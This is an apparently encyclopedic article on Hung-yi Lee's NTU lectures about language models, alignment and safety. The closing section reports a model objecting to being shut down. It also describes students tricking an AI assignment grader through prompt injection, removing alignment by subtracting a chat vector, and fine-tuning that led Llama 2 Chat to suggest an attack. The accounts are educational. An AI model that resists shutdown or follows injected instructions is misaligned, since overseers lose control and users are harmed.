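# Hung-yi Lee's Mandarin lectures on large language models, alignment and AI safety

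## Who Hung-yi Lee is and how his courses work

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) is a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University (NTU) in Taipei. He teaches machine learning, in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and posts recordings of his Mandarin lectures on YouTube. His early courses covered the field in general. Since 2023 he has spent more and more of the time on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, so his lectures now also cover how companies teach these models to behave, how the models go wrong, and what changes when they carry out tasks on their own.

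### Career and laboratory

Lee earned his master's degree in 2010 and his doctorate in 2012, both at NTU, according to the university's page *Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅)*. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, and most of another as a visiting scientist with the spoken language group of MIT's computer science laboratory. NTU hired him as an assistant professor in August 2014. Its staff record, *HUNG-YI LEE*, shows that he became an associate professor in September 2019 and a full professor in September 2023. He runs the Speech Processing and Machine Learning Lab, and the page *Principal Investigator* at NTU's AI research centre lists him as a fellow and board member of the International Speech Communication Association.

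The university's profile, *Prof. Hung-yi LEE*, explains that speech research takes a lot of human labour because people must label training data by hand, the tasks go well beyond transcription, and the world has more than 7,000 languages. One way to reduce this work is to pretrain a single model on unlabelled audio and reuse it for many tasks. *SUPERB* (2021), a benchmark from Lee and his collaborators, tests this reuse by giving pretrained speech models ten tasks with limited labelled data. The tasks cover what someone said, who said it, what it means, and cues such as tone of voice. Dynamic-SUPERB drops the separate training for each task and instead gives the model an instruction in words to carry out. The first version contained only classification tasks, and *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) expands the set to 180 tasks. The lab has also worked on attacks that fool speaker verification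 (software that checks a voice against a claimed identity), on probing pretrained models for what they have learned, and on meta-learning, in which a program learns how to learn.

### The courses from 2016 to 2026

The syllabus for the autumn 2016 course, *Machine Learning 2016 Fall* (2016), already has a YouTube link beside nearly every topic. It starts with regression (predicting a number) and gradient descent (adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors), continues through neural networks, and ends with one lecture on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), subtitled "Scratching the surface". The spring 2017 course covered much the same topics.

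In 2018 Lee taught generative adversarial networks (GANs) and reinforcement learning in depth. *Machine Learning and having it deep and structured 2018 Spring* lists eleven topics on GANs, in which one network produces fake images or text and a second learns to tell them from real examples, so that each improves against the other. Five more topics cover reinforcement learning, beginning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that limits how far a model can move in a single update. Developers later used PPO to train language models on human judgements, so these recordings are still useful. In his November 2025 slides, *大型語言模型的學習歷程* ("How large language models learn"), Lee refers students to the 2018 recording on PPO and a 2016 one on a simpler relative. The GAN material is more dated, as the homework on generating images moved to diffusion models in 2025 and to a newer technique,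 flow matching, in 2026.

By 2020 the course covered fifteen topics with one homework each, of which the best ten counted. Lee (2020), in *Machine Learning 2020*, told students they could do all of it at home. Several topics had little to do with raw accuracy. Explainable AI tries to get a reason out of a model along with its answer. Lifelong learning trains one model on task after task, but the model tends to forget the earlier ones. An adversarial attack changes a model's answer by altering the input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. In Lee's *機器學習課程速覽* ("A quick tour of the machine learning course"), the opening slides for 2022, a model labels a photograph a tiger cat with probability 0.64. After the attack it labels the photograph a starfish with probability 1.00, and Lee has to magnify the difference between the two pictures fifty times to show it.

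The same slides include a good example of his teaching. A classifier separates Pokémon from Digimon, two families of cartoon monsters, with 98.4% accuracy on test images, and Lee puts a row of exclamation marks after the score. He then explains that the classifier was using the colour of the background. All the Pokémon pictures were PNG files, whose transparent backgrounds turned black on loading, while most of the Digimon pictures were JPEGs. The example is a memorable way to teach students that a high test score can measure the wrong thing, a lesson that applies widely in AI safety.

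The courses also began to cover language models in these years. *Machine Learning 2021 Spring* has homework on the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and on BERT, an earlier text model from Google. *Machine Learning 2022 Spring* adds a recording on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and two sessions by a teaching assistant on attacks against language-processing systems. Students watched recordings of the core lectures before class, which left class time for new material.

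ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in spring 2023 Lee lectured on how it works, on scaling (the effects of bigger models and more data) and on emergent abilities (skills that appear only in large models). But the homework on the page of *Machine Learning 2023 Spring* (2023) still runs from regression to meta-learning, almost exactly as in 2021. The rules forbid students to use outside pretrained models or share code "with any living creatures".

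A conversation after one of those 2023 classes led to Lee's spring 2024 course, and he recounts it in the opening slides, *生成式人工智慧導論* ("Introduction to Generative AI"). A student asked how to make a machine sort articles into categories, and Lee gave the standard answer, which was to collect labelled examples and train a classifier. He then asked why the student wanted to know. When the student said it was for a start-up, Lee immediately said to forget that answer and use ChatGPT.

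The 2024 course therefore assumed no programming, university mathematics or earlier course in AI. Lee wanted students to know what goes on behind what he called the "magic", and when they would still have to build a model themselves. They also trained a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a size he called nothing special by 2024 but startling by 2019 standards. The course had also reversed its earlier rules. Students could use ChatGPT for their homework, and Lee told them that the teachers would use AI to grade it. The terms that National Taiwan University (2025) published for the autumn 2025 course keep the AI grading, but have students acknowledge that it can make mistakes and let them appeal.

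*Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) finally replaced the old list of homework. Its lectures cover AI agents, how language models work internally, pretraining and alignment, reasoning, and ways of editing or merging finished models. According to *National Taiwan University*, in the self-study guide csdiy.wiki, the 2025 course "differs greatly" from the 2023 version. In autumn 2025, Lee started again from the beginning in ten livestreamed lectures, which students at other universities could take for credit through a teaching alliance. *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) opens with how the agent OpenClaw works, then covers models that correct and improve themselves. Its first homework is about defending a language model against malicious instructions.

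### Audience in Taiwan and mainland China

Lee's YouTube channel had more than four million views and 48,000 subscribers in October 2019, according to an older page of his at National Taiwan University. The research centre's 2026 biography puts subscribers at over 350,000, roughly seven times as many. Enrolment is less clear. According to a newspaper headline on Lee's press list, 400 students took the course at once. For 2021, a student's GitHub record, *Machine Learning 2021*, shows 2,032 leaderboard entries for the first homework and 1,061 for the eleventh, though an entry need not be an enrolled student. National Taiwan University gave Lee its Distinguished Teaching Award, which it reserves for the top 1% of professors, in 2018. Other campuses also use the recordings. NTUT, a technical university in Taipei, recommends the 2024 series in a course outline as good viewing for meals, commutes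 and exercise.

Lee gained an audience in mainland China early. He taught a two-day course at the investment firm Sinovation Ventures in Beijing in July 2016. By 2019 other people had copied his lectures to Bilibili, a Chinese video site, for viewers who could not reach YouTube. The developer site CSDN lists them as a standalone course in *台湾大学李宏毅机器学习课程*.

The most substantial evidence is a book, *LeeDL Tutorial*, from Datawhale, an open-source group that has published free AI teaching materials since 2018. Datawhale first published notes on Lee's 2017 course. When these began to look dated, its volunteers rewrote them from the 2021 course and renamed them LeeDL Tutorial, according to a notice on GitLink, *Update README.md*. Posts & Telecom Press in Beijing published the printed version in 2024. For *LeeDL Tutorial*, Wang, Yang and Jiang (2024) selected what they thought was the best of the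 lectures, worked out every formula step by step and added material of their own. They praise Lee's humour and his many examples from anime, and Lee recommended the book on Twitter. Its repository on the code-sharing site GitHub had 15,087 stars (user bookmarks) in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 16,500 in April 2026, according to Star History, *datawhalechina/leedl-tutorial*.

Stars measure interest but are weak evidence of how many people finished a chapter. The book's contents are a better guide to what mainland readers get from Lee. It has chapters on adversarial attack, explainable AI and lifelong learning, and a short one on ChatGPT that covers common misunderstandings, pretraining and open research questions. It stops before the courses of 2024 to 2026, so someone who knows Lee only through LeeDL has missed nearly everything he teaches about alignment and agents.

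### The word chain

Lee has explained machine learning in the same way for a decade. In a 2016 article for the magazine 數理人文, he defined it as having a machine find a useful function, meaning a rule that turns an input into an output, such as a picture into the name of an object or a Go position into the next move. Finding one takes three steps. People supply a set of candidate functions, they use training data to define what makes one candidate better than another, and the machine picks the best. In his November 2025 slides, he applies these steps to language models, with the first two swapped.

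Lee calls the function that a language model computes 文字接龍, literally a chain of words, after a game in which players usually have to begin each word with the last character of the one before. In Lee's version, the machine just continues an unfinished text. The slides for the first lecture of 2024 at National Taiwan University use the example of a question about the highest mountain in Taiwan, which is 玉山 (Yushan, or Jade Mountain), and break the answer into three steps. Given the question, the function returns 玉. Given the question and 玉, it returns 山. Given the question and 玉山, it returns a marker showing that the answer is complete.

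A question has endless possible answers, but a language model builds its answer one token at a time, choosing each token from a finite list. Tokens are characters, words or parts of words, depending on the model. Choosing from a finite list is classification, a problem that machine learning had already handled for years. A language model takes unfinished text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lee compares this with an image recogniser, using the same probabilities for both. The recogniser gives a photograph 0.73 for bird, 0.18 for cat and 0.09 for dog. Given "the highest mountain in Taiwan is", the language model gives 0.73 to 玉, 0.18 to 大 and 0.09 to 人.

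Training pushes the probability of the correct token towards 1 by reducing cross-entropy. With a single correct answer, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. Here that is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and it would be zero if the model were certain of 玉. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function that determine these probabilities. A language model has billions of them. In Lee's account, all three stages of a model's training are rounds of the same game, with different teaching material.

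The name is a weak explanation because it makes the task sound trivial. It describes the model's output but not how the model gets it right. Lee addresses this with a second example. To continue "the boiling point of water is", a model needs a fact about the world as well as grammar, and it needs a different fact if the sentence begins "at low pressure". Learning enough facts to play the game well takes an enormous amount of text, which Lee illustrates with a picture.

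### Fifteen trillion tokens on paper

Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers have published the size of their training data, each learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Lee imagines printing that many tokens at 1,000 to a page, with 100 sheets to the centimetre. The stack would be 1,500 km high, reaching into outer space. Reading it at ten seconds a page would take 4,756 years, and Lee adds that someone who had begun in the Shang dynasty would still be reading today.

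The arithmetic is correct. Fifteen trillion tokens at 1,000 per page fill 15 billion pages, printed on one side only. At 100 pages per centimetre, the stack is 1,500 km high. At ten seconds per page, reading them would take about 4,756 years without sleep. The remark about the Shang is an understatement, since that dynasty began around 1600 BC and a reader finishing in 2025 would have started more than a thousand years before that. The same amount of text is modest for a computer. The next slide in the deck shows a public collection of web text, also 15 trillion tokens, that takes up 44 terabytes of disk space.

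## How Lee explains training and alignment

### Two meanings of alignment

Lee usually uses "alignment" to mean a part of training. In his November 2025 slides at National Taiwan University, the word covers supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which come after pretraining and teach a model how to respond. In AI safety, the word often means, more broadly, making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, including when the system is very capable. A model can go through SFT and RLHF and still fall short of that. So when Lee suggests that alignment is easy, he means that a little training can turn a base model into a decent assistant, not that it is easy to make a powerful system safe.

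### Before school, school and work

Lee compares pretraining to the years before school, SFT to school, and RLHF to working life. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

In pretraining, the model plays the word chain on web text with very little human involvement. It learns language and facts but not the habit of answering questions. Given a question about the highest mountain in Taiwan, a base model might continue with "Yushan", but it might also continue with "Who can tell me?", a list of multiple-choice options, or a question about the second-highest mountain, since web pages contain all of these. In the March 2025 National Taiwan University lecture *「預訓練–對齊」(Pretrain-Alignment) 範式的強大與極限* ("The power and limits of the pretrain–alignment paradigm"), Lee asks the base version of Meta's Llama 2 what machine learning is. It produces a reasonable definition and then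 repeats it word for word.

For SFT, people write questions together with the right answers. Lee's examples include "Who are you?", answered with "I am an AI", and a request for help hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, answered with a refusal. This work is expensive, so the data is limited, and a model trained only on it could learn a silly rule, such as answering "Yushan" whenever a question contains the character for mountain. In his March 2024 slides at National Taiwan University, Lee explains that pretraining helps because SFT starts from the pretrained parameters and does not move them far, and the silly rule is further from them than a sensible one. As evidence, he cites a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages. After fine-tuning only on English reading questions, it scored 78.8 on Chinese ones, while a model with no pretraining scored 78.1 after training on Chinese questions.

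In RLHF, people judge the model's answers and no longer write their own. This is less work and sometimes the only practical option. Lee's example is a poem ChatGPT 5.1 wrote in a classical form that requires eight lines. Anyone can check the number of lines, even though few people could write a good poem in that form.

### Scoring tokens and scoring answers

The stages also differ in what they measure. In pretraining and SFT, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is a sum over tokens:

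L = Σ lᵢ

Each lᵢ is the cross-entropy for one token, such as the 0.31 for 玉 in the mountain example. If the model then gives 山 and the end marker a probability of 1 each, the total stays at 0.31.

In RLHF, the sum is over whole answers:

L = −Σ rᵢ

rᵢ is the reward for one answer. Suppose the model earns +1 for answering "Yushan" and −1 for agreeing to help with something bad. The rewards cancel out, so L is 0. If it instead refuses the bad request and also earns +1 for that, L falls to −2.

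Lee shows why the difference matters with the refusal 我不可以教你, "I cannot teach you". Changing one character gives 我很可以教你, roughly "I can certainly teach you", which is almost perfect when compared token by token. Dropping the "I" from the refusal keeps its meaning but shifts every later character, so a position-by-position comparison marks nearly all of it wrong. A person scoring whole answers would give the dangerous reply −1 and the shortened refusal +1. Lee's example simplifies SFT, which gives the model the correct text so far and scores the next token rather than comparing finished answers. But his point holds, because the loss gives no extra weight to the token that reverses the meaning.

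One weakness of rewards is that they carry very little information. A person who marks down a poem for having the wrong number of lines knows the reason, but the model gets only the low score. Lee jokes that it may wonder whether the poem lacked depth. The training program also can't calculate how a small change to a parameter would affect the score, although it can do this with cross-entropy. The usual solution is policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of each token in a high-scoring answer and lower it in a low-scoring one. Because the model generates these answers itself, training can build on a method it already uses. SFT may instead train the model to use method B on a maths problem it was close to solving with method A.

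Asking people to score every answer would be slow, so developers train a reward model to predict their judgements and use it to do the scoring. They can also have a language model give the feedback. Lee justifies this with the premise that writing is hard and criticising is relatively easy. He applies it even to a model without alignment, which can write several answers, grade them by a set of instructions and train on the results. The premise is convincing for the eight-line poem but weaker for a long technical answer, where finding a mistake may take as much expertise as avoiding it. A reward model also learns any mistakes that its human judges make consistently.

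### Dotting the dragon's eyes

Lee's central claim is that alignment is 畫龍點睛, dotting the eyes of a painted dragon, a Chinese idiom for the small final touch that brings a work to life. Pretraining corresponds to painting the dragon. Lee applied the phrase to SFT in 2024 and to alignment as a whole in 2025, when he added that the dots have to go in the right place. He also concluded from the comparison that models mostly strengthen what they already know during alignment and have difficulty learning new skills.

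His best-known evidence is LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF (*LIMA*, 2023). On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Lee quotes this figure, but it includes ties, and the judges preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with Alpaca is more impressive, because judges tended to prefer LIMA even though Alpaca had trained on 52 times as many examples. The examples taught LIMA the manner of an assistant much better than they taught it when to refuse. Only 13 of them dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to just six of ten malicious prompts.

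Lee's example of well-chosen fine-tuning data is Ruozhiba (弱智吧, roughly "the idiots' forum"), a Chinese forum for absurd questions. One poster asks why a bank card is still frozen after a night in a pressure cooker. In *COIG-CQIA*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the Chinese model Qwen2-7B on one source of data at a time and had GPT-4o score the results. The model scored 83.5 with 240 items from Ruozhiba and 63.7 with 8,837 items from Zhihu, a general question-and-answer site. The researchers credit Ruozhiba's riddles and logical traps for the higher score. But the sources differed in their answers as well as their questions, so it is unclear from the experiment which made the difference. More data also helped when the researchers trained two other models on growing amounts of their full collection. One improved until about 24,000 examples, and the other improved throughout.

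Lee's third piece of evidence concerns facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and pretrained small models on their biographies. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could recite the text but answered almost none of the questions, however they were fine-tuned. According to Lee's slides, accuracy rose to 96% when pretraining included several versions of each biography.

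Lee explains the result with MyGO!!!!!, an anime band. If the only text about the band's singer gives her school, then her club, then her role in the band, a model may link the role to the whole preceding text and not to her name. Seeing the facts in different orders teaches the model to attach each one to the name, and Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern when they examined their models' internal representations. They also reached 86.6% without rephrasing, using a single version of each biography and mixing questions into pretraining from the start. In both cases the fix had to come during pretraining, which supports Lee's view. But the experiment tests whether a model can retrieve facts, so it is weak evidence about whether later training can teach a skill or a value.

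### Why a few tokens change so much

As his fourth piece of evidence, Lee cites *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which directly measures how much alignment changes a model's choice of tokens. The researchers had an aligned model write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position after the same text. On average, the base model's first choice matched the aligned model's token 77.7% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of the tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot".

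Lee's slides describe alignment as changing a model's behaviour either greatly or hardly at all, depending on how the models are compared. In March 2025 he titles one slide "behaviour differs greatly before and after alignment" and later ones "actual behaviour hardly differs". In November he writes that SFT leaves a model reborn, and then that alignment brings no essential change. The difference is large when each model writes its own answer from the beginning, and small when the base model only has to continue an answer that the aligned model has started. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differ most in the first few tokens, and those tokens influence everything that follows. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can continue with a fluent answer on its own.

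They also got base models to behave like assistants without further training by using a fixed prompt with three well-written examples. On strong base models, this matched or beat SFT and RLHF. So Lee is right that alignment changes few tokens, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much the change matters, since a single "cannot" can turn help with breaking into a network into a refusal.

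### Newer evidence

These results date from 2023 and 2024. In November 2025, Lee still thought that training after pretraining only adds finishing touches, even though developers had since put far more reinforcement learning into reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. He cited an October paper, *Reasoning with Sampling*, subtitled "Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think", and told students that a base model already has a chance of producing the right answer, which SFT and reinforcement learning make more likely.

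Other researchers are more cautious. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that the earlier studies show only that simple methods can achieve alignment to some degree, not how much of what alignment normally teaches is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds that supporters of the hypothesis have been measuring different things. Some count training examples, others count changed parameters, and others show that a good prompt is enough. Nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and critics took advantage of this. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how short a description or program can be.

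Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. If a base model solves a type of problem in one of twenty attempts, and in nineteen of twenty after reinforcement learning, then in Lee's terms training has strengthened an existing ability. To a user, though, the model has learned to solve the problem. Lee's thesis is well supported for facts and style, but it is hard to test for skills until researchers agree on how to distinguish strengthening a skill from learning a new one.

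### What alignment leaves in place

If alignment only adds the finishing touches to a model, what the model learned in pretraining is still there. Lee draws this conclusion in his March 2025 slides at National Taiwan University, saying that once a model has seen something in pretraining that it should not have, it is hard to really remove it. He bases this on *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which looks at what happens inside a model when training makes its language less toxic. The paper uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

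For safety, this means that a model that tends to refuse a request may still be able to fulfill it, and that more training can undo the refusal, even when nobody intends it to. Keeping dangerous material out of pretraining would be more thorough than teaching a model not to repeat it.

### Forgetting

Lee spent much of spring 2025 on how to change a finished model. In his April slides for National Taiwan University, *Post-Training & Forgetting*, he compares further training to brain surgery. He describes the danger, catastrophic forgetting, as a successful operation in which the patient dies, because the model loses old abilities while learning new ones.

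His main example is Llama 2 Chat, the aligned version of Llama 2, which tended to reply in English. When a user asked in Chinese how to get hold of a bank's changing passwords, it refused. After further training on Chinese text, it answered in Chinese and suggested a targeted attack. Another model, which was being trained to recognise emotion in speech, was not very accurate after one pass through the data, but it still answered in the format the user had asked for. After three passes it was more accurate but ignored the format.

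In autumn 2025 slides on lifelong learning at National Taiwan University, Lee tries to teach GPT-4o mini that the most handsome man in the world is Hung-yi Lee. The training damages the model's other answers, and Lee's explanation is "because you didn't ask". The loss covers only the tokens of the new answer, so a model that gives his name in reply to every "who is" question does just as well, and nothing in the training data discourages it.

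The simplest way to keep a model from forgetting old skills is to mix in some of the old training data, and Lee says that 5% is enough. *後訓練 (Post-Training) 概論* (2025), an anonymous set of lecture notes, attributes this to the old skill being hidden rather than lost, so a few examples bring it back. The old data may be unavailable, as with Llama 2 Chat, whose training data Meta did not release. In that case, Lee suggests having the model generate its own training data, either by making up questions and answering them or by putting the new answers into its own words.

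Later research supports this advice. The blog post *Retaining by Doing* (2026) summarises work by Chen, Razin and colleagues, who found that, on the tasks and models they tested, reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT, and that SFT on data close to the model's own outputs has a similar effect. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, by Lai, Zhao and colleagues, also finds that reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. But Lee told students in autumn 2025 that "the best post-training is no post-training", and advised them to try a better prompt or let the model look things up first. The 2026 course at National Taiwan University still covers forgetting, with homework called "Finetuning without Forgetting".

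### Editing and merging

National Taiwan University's *Model Editing* (2025) sets out three tests for changing a single fact in a model. The model must give the new answer (reliability), give it when the question is worded differently (generalization), and keep unrelated answers unchanged (locality). A harder version of the generalization test reverses the question. For example, a model edited to answer that the most handsome man is Hung-yi Lee should also give that fact when asked who Hung-yi Lee is.

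Lee's main example is a method called ROME, which he uses to make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Taipei. ROME finds the layer where the model connects the tower with its city. There, a table of numbers W turns a vector k, which stands for the tower, into one that leads to "Seattle". ROME searches for a vector v that leads to "Taipei" instead, then replaces W with W* so that W*k = v. It chooses W* to change other associations as little as possible, so the model should still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Lee also teaches a method that puts the new fact in the prompt, with examples of how to use it, without changing the model's parameters.

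Model merging combines sets of parameter changes from fine-tuning. In his National Taiwan University lecture *Model Merging*, Lee subtracts a model's original parameters from its fine-tuned ones to get a task vector. Adding this vector to another model built on the same base requires no further training. Adding two task vectors works best when they change different parameters, since otherwise one task can interfere with the other.

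Subtracting a task vector can remove knowledge from a model. In Lee's example, a Taiwanese model first explains that a certain word is a racial slur. After the subtraction, it describes the word as the name of characters in Japanese anime, so it can no longer warn people about the slur.

### Chat Vector

Lee's own research applies merging to the problem with Llama 2 Chat. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, a paper Lee co-wrote, train the base model on Chinese and then add the difference that alignment made to the English version:

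new model = model further pretrained in Chinese + (chat model − base model)

The part in brackets is the chat vector. Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then compared the chat vector with SFT on about 80,000 Chinese examples. GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten, and another OpenAI model flagged unsafe replies to sensitive prompts.

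| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe replies: insults | Unsafe replies: crime | Unsafe replies: physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then SFT | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Chinese pretraining + chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Chinese pretraining, then SFT + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then Chinese pretraining and SFT | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 2.5% |

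The chat vector greatly reduced unsafe replies about insults and crime, although unsafe replies about physical harm increased slightly. It also preserved the model's English. In one test, a smaller Llama 2 scored 1.64 in English after Chinese pretraining and SFT, compared with 7.04 after Chinese pretraining plus the chat vector. The method also worked in Korean and with Mistral's models.

These results fit the dragon thesis well, because they show that refusals learned mainly in English can be transferred to a Chinese model by adding the chat vector. Subtracting the same vector from Llama 2 Chat removes its alignment and gives back the base model.

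With this method, the new model sometimes reverts to English. One Chinese model with the full vector added replied in Chinese to only 20.9% of the safety prompts. Adding half the vector fixed the language, but unsafe replies about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Half the vector worked well only when the model had also gone through Chinese SFT. Huang and colleagues used no human judges and had no Chinese RLHF model for comparison, so they leave open whether a chat vector can replace RLHF.

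## How Lee explains errors, bias, attacks and testing

Lee says safety became a problem because language models can produce any text, including swear words, plagiarism and discriminatory remarks. Early in the spring 2024 course at National Taiwan University, he told students that nobody used to worry about AI saying the wrong thing, because a classifier could only pick from a fixed set of options. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can make mistakes, but only by picking the wrong label.

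The contrast explains why the range of possible errors grew, but a classifier with only a few options can still be unsafe. For example, one that sorts job applicants into "interview" and "reject" can discriminate.

In May 2024 Lee discussed what to do when a model still gets things wrong, whether it is biased, how to tell whether a model wrote a given sentence, and how people trick models. He told students at National Taiwan University that he mainly wanted to show them that these problems exist, and referred them to research papers for solutions.

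### Errors

Lee explains hallucination as a consequence of the word chain. His autumn 2025 slides at National Taiwan University show ChatGPT 4o, with web search turned off, giving a web address that does not exist. Addresses follow a regular pattern, so a model can easily produce a plausible one, and the word chain does not require the page to exist. Lee pictures the model in a dark little room where it sees only the text that people pass in. If someone asks for today's date, it can only make one up. The remedy is to include the date in the input, and Lee considers it people's job to supply enough information.

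But "I don't know" is also a possible continuation, and the word chain does not explain why models so seldom produce it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how developers train and test models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks developers already compete on, because adding more hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

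Models also guess when a question is incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), some questions left out what they referred to. Models gave 471 answers to these questions, and only 27 began by stating an assumption or pointing out the gap. Lee's advice to supply enough information is sensible, but users may not learn from the model's answer that something is missing.

Tone is also a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. In the same study, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

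In May 2024, Lee suggested asking the model how sure it is. In his example at National Taiwan University, the model labels "How is you?" ungrammatical and gives its confidence as 0.95. Another option is to read the probability the model assigned to its answer. *Wrong with Confidence* measured only doubts that models expressed without being asked, so its results are not evidence against either method. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

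Lee's other safeguard is to have separate programs check the model's finished answer for factual errors and harmful words. He calls this 亡羊補牢, mending the pen after losing a sheep. His example is a feature of Google's Gemini that searches the web and marks whether each statement has related information online. This helps catch an invented address, but related information doesn't prove a statement true, since many pages may repeat a mistake. The search may also find nothing for a statement that is true but obscure.

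People will probably always need to check some of what language models write. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof sets no minimum error rate, so it does not rule out large improvements.

### Bias

Lee tests for bias by changing the gendered words in a prompt and comparing the replies. In his example, a user complains that a boyfriend is ignoring them, and the model answers, "He's really awful!" When the complaint is about a girlfriend, the model answers that it is nothing. A second program scores the sentiment of the replies as 0 and 0.5, and the difference between the scores measures the bias.

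People can think of only so many prompts, so the next step is to train another language model to write them. This model acts as a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Reinforcement learning trains it to find prompts that widen the gap between the two replies, using the size of the gap as the reward. The bad cases it finds help developers identify problems but do not show how often ordinary users encounter them. The sentiment program may also be biased, which could account for some of the gap.

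Lee also uses a 2024 Bloomberg investigation into racial discrimination in résumé screening by OpenAI's GPT. A name can suggest a person's race even when the résumé doesn't mention it. His slides cover two jobs, HR business partner and software engineer, and include a two-dimensional map of names, plotted from the numbers that represent them inside a model. Other examples include occupational stereotypes in feedback written by GPT-4, and models' political leanings as measured by the online quiz 8values.

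Lee only shows that bias exists, and tells students that which biases developers should correct for fairness is outside the scope of the course. This keeps the lecture clear but leaves out the hardest part. A model should probably give men and women different answers about the risk of prostate cancer and the same answer about a salary. The swap test detects differences in both cases, but not whether they are justified.

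### Detecting AI text

One way to detect AI writing is to look for statistical differences from human writing. Another is to train a classifier on examples of both. Lee says this is "not easy!" He also shows research finding that certain words suddenly became unusually common in peer reviews at scientific conferences. This can suggest that many reviewers used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show which ones did.

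A watermark makes AI-written text easier to detect by adding a hidden pattern as the model writes. In Lee's simplified version, the developer divides all tokens into a green group and a red group. The program slightly raises the probability of green tokens at odd positions and red tokens at even positions. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the groups can check for it.

Suppose a ten-token sentence has these colours:

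green, red, green, red, red, red, green, red, green, green

The fifth and tenth tokens break the pattern, and the other eight fit it. If each token in ordinary writing has an even chance of fitting, at least eight out of ten will fit in about one sentence in 18, so this sentence is weak evidence. If 80 out of 100 tokens fit, the chance of getting that result by coincidence is below one in a billion.

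A watermark therefore needs a fairly long text in which the model had real choices. In the answer about Taiwan's highest mountain, for example, 山 is almost certain to follow 玉 whatever its colour. Editing can also disrupt the watermark, since in Lee's simplified scheme deleting the first token shifts every later token between odd and even positions and turns matches into mismatches. Lee notes that real methods are more complex, and that other researchers are working on ways to destroy watermarks. The method also depends on developers' cooperation, because text from a model without a watermark has no pattern to find.

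### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Lee introduces attacks by saying that language models can fall for fraud (詐騙) too. In his National Taiwan University slides, he distinguishes two kinds of attack by their target. Jailbreaking is aimed at the language model itself and gets it to say something no language model should say. Prompt injection is aimed at an application built on a model, such as an AI teaching assistant, and makes it neglect its duties. He compares jailbreaking to a person committing murder and arson, and prompt injection to a person bursting into song during class.

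The singing is a good comparison because a song is harmless in itself. Awarding full marks is not dangerous either, but it is wrong for a grading program to give them to a worthless essay. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests will not prevent this, because the request is harmful only in that application. The person who builds the application has to protect it as well.

Lee actually used an AI teaching assistant to grade assignments in his 2024 course. *Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, reports that 47% of students tried to trick it into giving them a higher score. The grader was very vulnerable to these attempts, although the teaching team could easily spot them. In a disclaimer, Lee says the lecture is meant to make people aware of the problem, not to encourage them to do the same.

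### What a model "thinks"

Lee opened another May 2024 lecture by telling language models that he was going to shut them down. *李宏毅_生成式導論 2024_第11講*, a student's notes on the lecture, describes Claude's reply as a little too human. Lee then discussed where such replies come from, using *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a paper on how to estimate which training texts most affected an answer. According to the notes, its researchers traced one model's objection to being shut down to science fiction in its training data. In the smallest model they tested, the texts that most affected the English answer had no connection with the answers in Korean or Turkish, but in the largest model they had a strong connection with both.

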